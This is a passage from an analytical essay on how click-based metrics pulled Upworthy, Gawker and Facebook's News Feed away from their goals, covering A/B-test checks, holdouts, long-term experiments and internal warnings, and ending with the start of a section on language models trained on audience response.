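All these tests depend on random assignment, which an editor can check by counting the people in each group. Suppose the software should divide 7,138 visitors equally between two headlines, but 3,750 see one and 3,388 see the other. For each headline, the chi-square test squares the difference from the expected count and divides it by the expected count, then adds up the results:

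181² / 3,569 + 181² / 3,569 ≈ 18.4.

Proper randomization would produce a value this large only about twice in 100,000 tests. The percentages alone (52.5 and 47.5) are not enough to detect the problem, because a similar split among 100 visitors would be normal.

Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* says the company runs this check before showing anyone a test's results. A test fails if chance would produce the imbalance less than 5 times in 10,000, and about 6 percent of Microsoft's tests do. In one of them, the news site MSN increased the number of items in a rotating display from 12 to 16, and engagement seemed to fall. Some people had used the new version so heavily that a filter wrongly classified them as automated programs and removed them from the data. After Microsoft corrected the error, the results showed that engagement had risen.

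The check takes almost no effort and works as soon as a test has enough visitors. With 1,200 tests a month, Microsoft's threshold would give a false alarm less than once a month, so a cluster of alarms would have pointed to the probable fault in Upworthy's randomization soon after it began. Instead, an outside scholar raised the problem with the Upworthy Research Archive about ten years later.

Passing the check does not prove that assignment was random. If a site showed one headline all morning and another all afternoon, the two groups could be the same size but contain different kinds of readers.

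### A holdout for the editor's first choice

A single headline has little effect on whether a reader returns, but months of similar headlines may have more. To measure this, an editor could record their first choice of headline for each story before seeing any test results. The site would always show these headlines to a random 5 percent of readers, the holdout, and show everyone else the headlines that won the most clicks. The holdout would see roughly what the base policy would have produced.

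If other readers click more than the holdout but don't return or subscribe more often, the extra clicks have brought the newsroom nothing lasting. If they return less often, choosing by clicks is driving readers away. With 20 million visitors a month, as Upworthy had in late 2014, a 5 percent holdout would contain a million people, and the site could detect a difference in return rates of just over 0.1 percentage points. A local newspaper with 50,000 monthly readers could detect only differences of about 2.3 points or more.

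The holdout would reduce the site's clicks by less than half a percent if click-winning headlines attract 10 percent more clicks than editors' first choices. Upworthy already had software that could show different headlines to different people. Recognizing the same readers for months would be harder, because people use several devices and delete the cookies that identify their browsers. Readers would then move between groups, which would make any real difference look smaller. Members of the holdout would also see the click-winning headlines when their friends shared them on Facebook.

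A more serious weakness is that editors learn from the tests. If their first choices come to resemble the winning headlines, the two groups will see similar headlines, and the difference between them will shrink as the drift gets worse. An editor who never saw test results could choose the holdout's headlines, but the drafts would still come from writers who had seen them. Even then, the holdout would measure only how the newsroom chooses among headlines, not how clicks have changed the headlines its writers propose.

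Large technology companies already keep holdout groups. In *The consumer welfare effects of online ads*, Collis describes a nine-year comparison based on a holdout at Facebook.

### Long experiments that contradicted short ones

In early 2000 Google gave some users 20, 25 or 30 search results per page instead of 10. According to Hindman, the company found after six weeks that people who got 30 results were doing 20 percent fewer searches. Google eventually traced the drop to speed, since a page with 30 results took 0.9 seconds to load and a page with 10 took 0.4. The delay made little difference over a day or two, but people came back slightly less often each time. A loss of 3.7 percent a week compounds to 20 percent in six weeks, so a test lasting one or two days could easily have missed it.

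Google's advertising team later developed a way to separate such slow changes from immediate ones. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, tested whether showing people more ads, or worse ones, taught them to ignore ads. They first showed two groups the same ads to confirm that the groups behaved alike. One group then saw more ads, or worse ones, for about three months, after which both groups saw the same ads again. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what people had learned.

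This design gives no answer until the end, so the team added another group. Every day, they chose new people who had seen only the usual advertisements and showed them the new version for that day. Both groups then saw the same thing, but only the long-term group was used to it. A growing gap between the groups showed that people were learning to ignore or trust the advertisements.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) attributes this learning to the quality of the advertisements people had seen or clicked on. Google cut the number of advertisements in its mobile search by about half over two years, which the team says benefited both users and the business. More advertisements would probably have looked more profitable in a short test.

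A newsroom could use the same method to look for "headline blindness." For three months, it would show one group of readers click-winning headlines and another group plain ones. It would then show both groups identical headlines for a few weeks. If the first group clicked less than the second during those weeks, its members had probably learned to distrust the site's headlines. The newsroom could run this test without deciding which style was better journalism.

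Other companies have found similar reversals. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected the examples below for a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking, including one against clickbait | After one month, more activity, with about 0.4 percent more impressions | After two years, less activity |
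| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | After a year, more time spent |
| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, 0.5 percent less watch time | After three months, more watch time |
| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | More effort spent refining searches | People came back less often |

Facebook's experiment with quality signals is the closest to the newsroom case. Anyone who stopped it after a month would have concluded that the clickbait signal was reducing activity for no benefit. But Facebook removed several signals at once, so although the clickbait signal was one of the two with the biggest effect, the later decline may not be due to clickbait alone.

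Sigerson and colleagues stress that reversals like these are rare and that published examples overstate how common they are. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time. Microsoft found no test in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. But two months may be too short to reveal reversals that take a year, and the workshop named changes to content quality as one of the exceptions. Choosing headlines for clicks is a change of that kind.

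The effects of advertising also vary. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) hid 82 percent of the advertisements that a group of Facebook users would have seen, and their time on the site rose by only 6 percent. A newsroom therefore could not assume that its readers would react as Google's users did, and would have to run its own experiment.

That experiment would need to run for months. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect follows an exponential curve, as the changes in Google's study did, 15 percent of it would appear after a week and 88 percent after three months.

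These experiments support P5 only for sites with many readers and capable engineers. Google used its long-term studies to change its advertising auction in 2011, before Upworthy existed, so such measurement was already possible, but few newsrooms could have run similar studies without help. The experiments measured activity and return visits, which are still proxies, since people may return to a site that misinforms them.

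### Asking readers and rating headlines

A site could ask readers directly whether an article was worth their time, choosing perhaps one in every thousand at random. If the share who said yes fell from 70 to 67 percent while the click-through rate rose, the newsroom would have detected drift, at least from its readers' point of view. Detecting that fall takes about 3,800 answers in each period, so if one person in 20 replies, the site has to ask about 75,000 people each time.

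The people who reply may not be typical. A question at the end of an article reaches only readers who get that far, so satisfaction could appear to rise because disappointed readers had already left. The site can reduce this problem by asking some visitors the next day about a story they opened, including those who left after a few seconds. It could also ask a factual question about the story to find out whether readers learned anything.

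The survey would be more useful if it were attached to headline tests, because editors would then learn whether the headline with the most clicks also left the most people satisfied (the correlation r in the earlier model). The survey would still not measure a story's value to people who never read it, such as residents of a town whose water supply a newspaper helps to clean up.

To get blind ratings, which do not depend on who replies, a newsroom would take a random sample of its articles each month and show raters only the headlines. The raters would write down what each headline led them to expect, then read the article and decide whether it met that expectation. They would not know the article's date, author or click count. Each batch would mix articles from different years, so that a gradual change in the raters' standards would not look like a change in the headlines.

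About 200 headlines per period are enough to detect a fall from 90 to 80 percent in the share whose articles deliver what the headline promises. Upworthy produced about 200 pieces a month in early 2014, according to Digiday's *Scoreboard*. At ten minutes each, one person could have rated them all in about 33 hours a month without special software. The results could have been ready within a couple of weeks.

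Two people should rate each headline, because "kept its promise" is a matter of judgment. Suppose they agree on 85 percent of headlines and each says "kept" 80 percent of the time. Two people answering at random in those proportions would agree 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so the raters have achieved

(0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 53 percent

of the possible agreement beyond chance. If this figure were close to zero, the newsroom would need a clearer definition before trusting the ratings.

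Ratings like these would have tested a common complaint about Upworthy, but a site could score perfectly by publishing accurate headlines on trivial stories. A newsroom that claims to inform the public also needs raters to judge whether the stories matter, and the raters will probably agree less about that than about whether headlines are accurate.

### Tracking language and sources of traffic

A newsroom could count words in its headlines each month to track the share with negative words, the share that leave out the subject of the story, and the share about politics or local affairs. Drift is more likely if features that win clicks keep becoming more common and nothing in the news explains the change. Detecting a rise from 20 to 30 percent in the share of headlines with negative words takes about 290 headlines per period, so a site that publishes 200 a month could compare one quarter with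 the next.

The counts alone cannot detect the gap, because they include no independent measure of the goal. A war, an epidemic or better reporting on a scandal makes headlines more negative. Word lists can also miss new ways of attracting clicks. Ottaviani and colleagues distinguish clickbait as a familiar style from clickbait as whatever draws the most clicks. A newsroom could drop the style once readers recognized it and keep misleading them with different wording. The counts are most useful for deciding when to commission ratings or a survey.

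The share of traffic from one source is even easier to monitor. If Facebook supplies 60 percent of a site's visits and halves its referrals, the site loses 30 percent of its traffic. A growing share therefore gives editors more reason to adapt their stories to Facebook's ranking, whether or not they have done so yet.

Hindman gives the example of the Washington Post's Social Reader, an app that showed people's Facebook friends what they were reading. It had over 17 million users at its height, and Facebook staff had helped build it. In late spring 2012 Facebook changed its design and ranking without warning, and the app's traffic collapsed almost overnight. The Post had closed it by December. Monitoring where the app's traffic came from would have shown the risk of losing it, but not when the loss would come.

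Referral data can understate this dependence, because some visits from Facebook's mobile app aren't labeled as coming from Facebook. For the Guardian article mentioned earlier, Facebook's true share of visits could have been between 20 and 59 percent. A falling share is not necessarily an improvement, since it may mean only that Facebook has cut the site's reach.

### Learning from past tests

A newsroom that has run many headline tests can check whether the headlines that raised clicks also brought more readers back a month later. For each test, it calculates the difference in clicks and the difference in returns between two versions, then fits a line through the results from all the tests. The slope estimates how many extra returns come with each extra click. A slope near zero suggests that clicks are a poor guide to returns, and a negative slope is more worrying because it suggests that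 headlines that raise clicks tend to lower returns.

The obvious calculation tends to make clicks look better than they are. Some people both click and return more often than others, whatever headline they see. If more of them happen to land in one group, that group will have more clicks and more returns even if the headline made no difference. In expectation,

slope = (C + c) / (V + v),

where V is the true variation in the effects on clicks and C is how far the true effects on clicks and returns vary together. The small letters are the same quantities for chance errors.

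Suppose that each group has 3,569 people, that true click rates typically vary by 10 percent around Upworthy's average, and that clickers return 40 percent of the time and others 20 percent (all but the group size and average click rate are invented). If headlines have no effect on returns at all, then C = 0, and in millionths

slope = (0 + 1.7) / (4.6 + 8.4) ≈ 0.13.

The newsroom would conclude that 100 extra clicks brought 13 returning readers, when they brought none. Running more tests of the same size would make it more confident in this false conclusion.

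One solution is to randomly split the people in each test into two halves and measure clicks in one half and returns in the other. Luck in one half is unrelated to luck in the other, so c disappears and the expected slope in this example is zero. Noise in the click measurements still makes a real relationship look weaker than it is.

Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, applied a related method to 123 past tests at Netflix. They treat clickbait as a classic misleading proxy, because engaged users may stay longer, but adding clickbait does not make users stay. For each possible rule, they used part of the data from every test to pick a winner and the rest to measure how well that winner served Netflix's long-term goal. They estimated that a new rule would increase the total gain by 33 percent. Chance could produce such an advantage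 7 to 9 percent of the time, so the evidence was moderate, but Netflix adopted the rule.

Chou's 2026 study examines Netflix tests in which clicks were the proxy for plays, the outcome that mattered more. Clicks were about six times as sensitive to changes in the product. Across 15 tests with 50 versions, changes that increased clicks also tended to increase plays. For a test with 5 million people per version, the best rule weighted clicks at 52 percent and plays at 48 percent. Below about 2 million people, it used clicks alone because plays were too noisy.

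This is a point in favor of newsrooms that relied on clicks. If clicks and the real goal move together, a small site may do better to optimize for clicks than for a goal it can barely measure. But Netflix had checked that relationship, and a click is much more closely tied to a play than to an informed public. Chou's simulations also show that an imperfect proxy becomes more dangerous in larger tests. With more participants, even tiny increases in the proxy become statistically significant, so a company that looks only at the proxy approves more changes that do nothing for its goal.

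*PROXIMA* (2026) sets three conditions for a reliable proxy. Effects on the proxy must correlate with long-term effects across experiments, the proxy must usually lead to the same decision as the long-term measure, and both must be true for every group of users. The last condition would matter at a site like Upworthy, where clicks might predict return visits among loyal readers but not among people who came from Facebook to see one video.

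Most newsrooms would struggle to do any of this because they have too few long experiments. Sigerson and colleagues warn that companies tend to stop tests with very large effects early, so tests that run for months are not typical. Simulating readers with a language model would not solve the problem. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* points out that simulated clicks would stand in for real clicks, which would stand in for long-term outcomes, so both substitutions would have to be valid.

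### Engaged time and attention minutes

Some companies responded to the weaknesses of clicks by choosing a better target. In February 2014 Upworthy announced that "attention minutes" would become its main measure of success. It wanted a measure that favored stories people enjoyed and found valuable, and was prepared to lose some visitors and pageviews, according to Nieman Lab's *You won't believe Upworthy's new way of measuring audience engagement* (2014). Existing tools had been little help. Google Analytics once calculated that the average user spent 21 minutes on the site, a figure Upworthy did not believe.

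Upworthy's *Implementing Attention Minutes, Part 1* (2014) explains the calculation. A second counted if the page was in the active window and the reader had done something, such as scroll, click or move the mouse, within a set time (five seconds in the published code). A second also counted if a video was playing.

Chartbeat's engaged time is similar. Chartbeat's *Engagement Tracking* describes a five-second window that restarts whenever the reader does something. An earlier version of the metric stopped counting only after 30 seconds without activity.

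These details affect which stories look successful. If someone reads for a minute and scrolls every 15 seconds, that counts as about 20 seconds under the five-second rule and the full minute under the 30-second rule. If someone plays a one-minute video, that counts as a full minute under Upworthy's rule, even if they don't watch it. A newsroom that used attention minutes to compare a difficult article with a video would therefore favor the video, and most of what Upworthy published at the time was video.

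Attention minutes corrected one fault of clicks, because a reader who left immediately added almost nothing to the total. But the total still depended on the number of clicks. If 150 people spend two minutes each on an article, the total is 300 minutes. If a more exaggerated headline attracts 190 people who stay for an average of 1.7 minutes, the total is 323, so the second headline scores higher even though its readers leave sooner. Comparing the average time per reader would reveal this, but that average can also mislead, because a headline that attracts only a few devoted fans can score well.

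Upworthy soon used attention minutes for more than checking its work. Digiday reported that the site relied on them to help decide which pieces to promote most heavily and cited them in response to accusations of clickbait. The World Economic Forum's *It's not what you read, it's how long you read it for* (2014) quotes Upworthy's head of marketing, Ed Urgola, calling them "a core company goal" that influenced everything from the site's design to its emails. Once attention minutes were a target, staff had a reason to increase them even in ways that did not make the stories more valuable.

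The surviving evidence does not show whether Upworthy's staff did this. YouTube used a similar target for longer. In 2012 it began to favor videos that people spent more time watching, partly to discourage clickbait. YouTube says views immediately fell by 20 percent, a drop it accepted. But people also spent time on videos they later regretted watching, so YouTube started asking viewers to rate videos and counting "valued watchtime." Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube was still working on a measure of "quality watch time," after years of criticism from inside and outside the company of its focus on watch time.

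Watch time was probably an improvement on clicks, since a deceptive title no longer helped if viewers left at once. A replacement target can fail in a new way and still do less harm than the old one. How soon it fails depends on how easily people can raise it without serving the goal. Long videos and automatic playback easily raise watch time. A reader's considered rating is harder to manipulate, although a site can still influence it by choosing when to ask.

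Even return visits can become a poor measure once they are a target. Sigerson and colleagues report an example from their workshop in which engagement after seven days had predicted engagement after 60 days in past tests. A team could exploit this by sending users a notification every seven days. Engagement on the seventh day would rise, but it would no longer predict engagement after 60 days.

A newsroom can guard against this by keeping one measure, such as the blind headline ratings, out of its targets and bonuses, and by not telling writers which articles the raters will see. Writers then have little to gain from working toward the ratings. But managers under pressure to increase traffic can easily ignore a measure that affects nobody's pay.

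## Warnings that were available and what was done about them

A measurement can prevent drift only if the result reaches someone able and willing to act on it. Upworthy, Gawker and Facebook all had signs that audience response was pulling published work away from its purpose, and all eventually changed something. They were slow for different reasons. Upworthy had not measured whether it was serving its mission. At Gawker, people saw the problem, but the owner did not hear about it for months. Facebook's researchers had evidence within a year, and its chief executive eventually heard the case for a fix but prioritized the metric. Failing to detect drift counts against P5 only if detection was impossible, but failing to respond to a known problem raises doubts about P4.

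### Upworthy changed course after its traffic fell

Upworthy's staff could have subtracted each day's new viewers from its total viewers to see how many people were coming back. Suppose, using invented figures, that 400,000 of the site's million viewers on an ordinary day were returning, and that this rose to 600,000 of 3 million on a day in a viral month. If the total later fell back to a million but returning viewers stayed at 600,000, some of the newcomers had probably liked what they found. If returning viewers also fell back to 400,000, the hits had left no lasting audience. Upworthy could have made this check early in 2014, a few months after its record November.

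Upworthy's figures for return visits and session length would have been hard to interpret. Facebook had changed its ranking in December 2013, so people who enjoyed Upworthy may have stopped returning because they no longer saw its posts. Session length can rise even when viewers regret the visit. Upworthy could have learned from these figures that it was not winning loyal readers, but not that it was neglecting its mission, because neither measured whether a story mattered.

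Upworthy publicly changed course in March 2015, 16 months after the peak. In the apology, co-founder Peter Koechley said "We sort of unleashed a monster" and that he looked forward to saying goodbye to clickbait, according to Business Insider. AdExchanger's *Upworthy's Original Content Pays Off* reports that Amy O'Leary, the new editorial director, clamped down on clickbait that month. By July, according to Ingram (2015) in *Upworthy pivoted, and you'll never guess what happened next*, Upworthy had dismissed some of its writers, hired about five others and retired the job title "curator," which it had used for people who found and repackaged other people's material. Its editorial staff of about 30 included fact-checkers as well as data analysts.

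Lost traffic probably prompted much of this. Digiday's *Upworthy's original content push is starting to show results* attributes the new strategy to a plunge in traffic, although in Digiday's *Upworthy goes clickbait-free*, co-founder Eli Pariser called it a natural evolution. O'Leary told Ingram that Upworthy had dropped the old headline style once imitators flooded social networks with it. But eight months into the new strategy, Digiday still found teasing headlines among the site's most-viewed stories.

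Pariser also blamed the decline largely on Facebook's wish to promote its own content, according to KPBS (2017). A manager who believes that has little reason to see falling traffic as a sign of problems with the work. Upworthy changed its material but continued to rely on audience response. O'Leary's team kept studying every metric that might show a reader's interest, and wanted to apply the methods behind viral entertainment to subjects such as climate change and racism.

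### What Gawker's owner heard

Gawker in 2014 closely fits the definition of drift, because its proxy rose while its owner thought its work was getting worse. In a December memo reproduced in Digiday's *Nick Denton to Gawker staff*, Nick Denton reported that the company's monthly American audience had grown by a fifth. He also wrote that Gawker had been "nowhere" on the Edward Snowden affair and that its celebrity gossip was emptier than usual. He called the problem "the drift this year." The company's biggest hit of 2014, with over 16 million views, was a compilation of people failing at the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity stunt. According to Truthdig's *Gawker's Founder Has Doubts About the Facebook Model of Journalism*, Denton later asked what such a success did for the company's brand at the end of the year, and added, "are you measuring that?"

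For about a year from the summer of 2013, Denton was away or preoccupied with software, and nobody else had real authority. "Who raised the alarm? Would I have even heard it?" he wrote. He did hear from two people. Andrew Gorenstein, the head of advertising sales, warned him that the company was going in the wrong direction, though Gorenstein may have meant its management as much as its stories. Tommy Craggs, who edited the sports site Deadspin, told Denton that he just wanted to break a story. Denton took responsibility for the silence of the others, who might have been afraid to speak.

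Denton then acted quickly. He gave Craggs charge of all eight main sites, agreed to share major decisions with six other managers, and ended the traffic bonuses early in 2015. But the Big Board stayed up, and the company still collected figures on each writer's cost per visitor, as the Tow Center's *A Moment of Convergence on Metrics?* notes. Craggs was not worried about losing traffic, partly because writers had spent years learning which stories attracted visitors. If he was right, removing the incentive would not quickly undo its effect, because it had already changed which stories writers thought of.

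Denton had also warned in an earlier memo that "relentless and cynical traffic-trawling is bad for the soul," as quoted in Adweek's *Nick Denton's Change of Heart*. But the company kept rewarding traffic. It also tried a bonus for conversation with readers, worth perhaps 1 or 2 percent of a site's monthly budget. Petre found that staff questioned whether the bonus was fair because managers had no way to count good conversation.

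Curbed, a blog network founded by Gawker's former managing editor Lockhart Steele, had already corrected the same mistake by dropping its traffic bonuses after Vox Media bought it in 2013. Steele said in Digiday's *Publishers sour on traffic-based bonuses* that such bonuses had made sense when Gawker was short of money, but that the company kept them too long.

### What Facebook's researchers found

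Facebook had research tools that Upworthy and Gawker lacked. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists a survey of a holdout from 2018 among the internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021. Facebook could therefore compare the opinions, as well as the clicks, of people with and without a ranking change.

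The table below covers the main warnings after Facebook adopted its MSI formula in January 2018. It combines accounts by Hagey and Horwitz, by Metz, and from *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021).

| Date | Evidence | Who had it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2018 | In repeated surveys, many users felt that their feeds had become worse | Data scientists | No reported change in response |
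| Fall 2018 | BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that divisive posts spread best | A top Facebook official, then data scientists | Data scientists cited the complaint in a memo |
| November 2018 | Posts with more negative comments got more clicks | Researchers and integrity staff | Staff discussed the incentives |
| April 2019 | Political parties in several countries said the formula rewarded negative posts | Researchers and other staff | A data scientist proposed limits on reshares |
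| Second half of 2019 | "Angry" reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts | Data scientists and managers | A plan to lower their weight worldwide failed at the last minute |
| Spring 2020 | In early tests, a limit on the boost for reshares reduced false content | Mark Zuckerberg | Facebook adopted the limit for civic and health posts only |
| September 2020 | Users disliked getting "angry" reactions to their own posts | Ranking staff | Facebook cut the reaction's weight to zero |

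In his email, Jonah Peretti wrote that the formula "isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions." He listed junk science, extremely disturbing news, gross images and posts that exploited racial divisions among the material that did well. Facebook had the data to check this complaint.

The November 2018 memo "Does Facebook reward outrage?" reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts drew more negative comments, and that the pattern was similar across 13 other popular publishers and websites. It predicted that some publishers would do the right thing while others maximized profit at their audience's expense. It concluded that the incentives did not appear "to be aligned with our mission."

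The pattern does not prove that anger caused the clicks. A post that reaches people beyond a publisher's usual readers, or one that reports a serious scandal, will probably attract both more clicks and more hostile comments. But the memo also covered BuzzFeed's competitors, and BuzzFeed could not have learned about them from its own figures.

In the April 2019 note on political parties, Spanish parties said they felt "trapped in an inescapable cycle" of the negative campaigning described earlier, and many parties worried about the long-term effects on democracy. The same year, Facebook's Civic Integrity team wrote that the company was "creating perverse incentives" for the media, according to The Washington Post's *'Definitely not the results we want'* (2021). A chart showed that opinion-heavy sites such as Breitbart and the Daily Wire got more clicks per employee than The New York Times,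 which helps explain why original reporting was a poor investment for a publisher seeking clicks on Facebook. A site that comments on other people's reporting will always need fewer staff, so the chart does not show that any publisher's work had become worse.

The people with the evidence often lacked the power to act on it. BuzzFeed could see which of its stories failed but did not control the formula. One Facebook employee wrote under the November memo, "I really hope we can change the incentives." An engineer told Warzel (2017) about an earlier internal forum post that listed highly partisan sites getting more traffic from Facebook than CNN did. Colleagues agreed that this was crazy but asked, "what do you want us to do about it?"

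### Which warnings stood out at the time

The warnings that proved right are easy to pick out in hindsight. When Facebook decided to count emoji reactions five times as much as likes, a staff member asked, "to play devil's advocate," whether the feed would become more controversial (Nieman Lab, 2021). Data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. But the staff member had offered no data, and an executive could hardly have halted a launch over every such question.

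In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former member of the integrity staff points out that anyone at Facebook could post about anything on its internal network, and that many of the people in the leaked discussions had no part in the decisions. Because the names are blacked out, outsiders can't easily tell an expert's finding from a passing remark. A whistleblower's collection is also likely to contain more warnings than reassurances.

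Several kinds of evidence pointing the same way deserve more attention than one complaint. Suppose that 5 percent of internal complaints concern a serious problem, and that each independent kind of supporting evidence is five times as likely to appear if the problem is serious (both figures are invented). With k kinds of evidence, the odds that a complaint is serious are

(1/19) × 5^k.

The probability is 5 percent with no supporting evidence, 21 percent with one kind, 57 percent with two and 87 percent with three. By April 2019 Facebook had user surveys, click data on 14 publishers and websites, and testimony from political parties in several countries. These sources were not fully independent. Peretti's email may have prompted the study that began with BuzzFeed, and the political parties and publishers all had an interest in blaming the formula. The probability in this example was therefore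 below 87 percent, but still far above that of an ordinary complaint.

Facebook also had reassuring evidence. In 2018 the formula increased daily use and revenue, and users found posts shared by close contacts more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. Keeping the formula that summer, while investigating the poor survey results, was defensible. Having done little by the end of 2019 was harder to defend, and by the spring of 2020 staff had tested a specific remedy.

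### What the decision-makers did

The remedy targeted posts that spread through long chains of reshares. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing "deep reshares," which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Staff later focused on "downstream MSI," which raised a post's ranking if the software predicted that people further along the chain would comment on it or share it. After the early tests, Facebook reduced this boost for civic and health information.

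Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other subjects. In an April 2020 memo, she wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing this, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI partly to measure whether time on the site was good for people. Now a fall in MSI was enough reason to leave a known source of false and divisive material in place. About 16 months later, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

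Zuckerberg had weakened an earlier proposal too. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes a plan called Sparing Sharing to reduce the influence of hyperactive users. Someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 items affected the ranking more than someone who did so with 15, and the most active accounts were unusually partisan. Joel Kaplan, the company's policy chief, was concerned about the plan's effect on publishers with enthusiastic followings. Zuckerberg approved the plan but cut its weighting by 80 percent, and people briefed on the meeting said he asked staff not to bring him anything like it again.

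Senior executives also saw a 2018 presentation with the line "Our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness." Kaplan said he had approved some changes to improve civic discussion and was trying to bring "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to the others. A former manager who helped set up the review process said it arose from a reasonable fear that engineers might let their own politics influence the platform.

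Facebook's "bad for the world" experiments provide the clearest evidence of a choice between quality and use. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that the company trained software to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world", then ranked those posts lower. People saw less objectionable material but opened Facebook less often. Staff then tried a weaker penalty on a larger set of posts. This version left more objectionable material in the feed than the first but did not reduce visits, and Facebook approved it. A spokesman said the company never made a News Feed change solely because of its effect on time spent.

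Facebook could also act quickly. Days after the 2020 election, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to a secret score of news publishers' quality. The change made mainstream outlets more visible and highly partisan pages less visible. Some employees wanted to keep it, but executives said they had always meant it to be temporary.

Some protections failed for a technical reason. Facebook could halve the ranking score of a harmful post, which was usually enough to push it far down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but some scored as much as a billion, and halving those scores still left the posts at the top. Until then, managers could easily have believed that the penalty was working.

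Facebook was slow to reduce the weight it gave the "angry" reaction, but the change worked. Proposals to reduce it began circulating in July 2019, 14 months before the company cut it to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity did not fall. The final choice was partly about public relations. Metz reports that staff asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable."

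The reaction had never contributed much to the feed as a whole. A 2020 document counted 63 billion likes, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million "angry" reactions a week. With the original weights, the angry share of the points from these three would have been

(0.429 × 5) / (63 + 11 × 5 + 0.429 × 5) ≈ 1.8 percent.

Reason (2021) objected that coverage of the story had played down the "love" reaction, which had the same weight as "angry" and was about 25 times as common. This fairly corrects the idea that the "angry" button dominated the News Feed. But angry reactions were concentrated on the worst posts, so Facebook could improve the feed by ignoring them, at little other loss. Comments and reshares were worth many more points, and Zuckerberg was less willing to accept a drop in them.

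Facebook spokesman Andy Stone responded to the reports by writing, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," and cited research that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is a strong reply to anyone who blames the 2018 formula for polarization in general, but it does not address the narrower complaint that the formula rewarded publishers for divisive posts, which could be true even if the formula had no measurable effect on national politics.

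### Whether "emergent" still fits after a warning

None of these documents shows that anyone at Facebook wanted angrier news, and Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* describes the emoji weights as a case of unintended consequences. Facebook found that it could remove the harm without losing activity by setting the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, and it left the weight there. If it had wanted anger for its own sake, it would have restored the weight. P4 therefore remains literally true.

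Calling a problem emergent explains less once people know about the harm and carry on. In 2018, ranking staff chose weights to encourage conversation and publishers copied the posts that spread, but nobody chose the combined result. By April 2020, Zuckerberg had heard the case for reducing the boost to reshares more widely and had made his approval depend on how it affected MSI. The problem was emergent when it began, but a decision best explains why the boost to reshares continued.

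An emergent decision process could explain why some integrity proposals failed in review, but not why others failed after reaching Zuckerberg, who had the power to settle disagreements between departments. Each major proposal needed approval from engineering managers and the policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments. If each of these five groups independently approved 80 percent of proposals, only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33 percent would pass all five, even though every group supported most of them.

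The newsrooms' responsibility also depends on what they knew and could change. Denton acted within weeks of admitting that Gawker had drifted, so "emergent" still describes most of what happened in 2014. His earlier memo shows, however, that he could have foreseen it. Peretti knew by the fall of 2018 what Facebook's formula rewarded but could not change it. If BuzzFeed published divisive posts for reach after that, it did so knowingly, though under pressure from Facebook, which it depended on.

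### The case that this was ordinary business

A skeptic could argue that these were commercial choices from the start. Gawker sold advertising, Facebook sold its users' attention, and Upworthy needed a large audience. Each did what made money, and managers expressed regret when the side effects became embarrassing. The Cato Institute argues that newspapers face similar incentives, because a carefully reported story that makes nobody angry may go unnoticed online, and unread stories do not advance careers.

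Much of the evidence supports this view. Facebook adopted MSI partly because people were using the site less, and it chose the version of the "bad for the world" filter that did not reduce visits. Upworthy apologized after its traffic collapsed. Even Denton's decision to end traffic bonuses while Gawker's audience was growing had a commercial side, since he wrote that the company could never play the viral game "as shamelessly as BuzzFeed."

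A profit motive explains the delay over the "angry" reaction less well. Lowering the reaction's weight turned out not to reduce activity, so a company interested only in profit had good reason to test the change when staff proposed it in 2019. A staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution won out" because the company did not want to distinguish between different emotions. That sounds more like institutional hesitation than a calculation about revenue.

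These companies chose their metrics largely for commercial reasons, as the skeptic says, but that doesn't mean they chose all the consequences. The commercial explanation works best when a manager could see both the harm and what would be lost by reducing it, as Zuckerberg could in April 2020. It explains less about Upworthy in 2013, when staff could see clicks on a dashboard but had no figure for what readers or the mission might be losing.

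## Language models optimized for audience response

If newsrooms were an early case of emergent institutional misalignment, a likely place to find later cases is where a language model takes over the writer's part of the loop. The model produces texts, its developers train it on the ones an audience preferred, and it then writes more like those. Researchers can study this loop more closely than they could study Upworthy, because they can keep a copy of the model from before the training to use as the base policy.

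### Headlines from a model

Newsrooms already use models to write headlines, mostly as suggestions that an editor can reject. In a 2024 Reuters Institute survey of British journalists, 16 percent used AI at least monthly to generate parts of articles, such as headlines, and 10 percent to write first drafts (Thurman and colleagues, *AI Adoption by UK Journalists and Their Newsrooms*). These shares are probably higher now. Some newsrooms have gone further. CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) describes a plan at Cleveland.com for a chatbot to turn reporters' material into articles, which an "AI rewrite specialist" then checks for errors.

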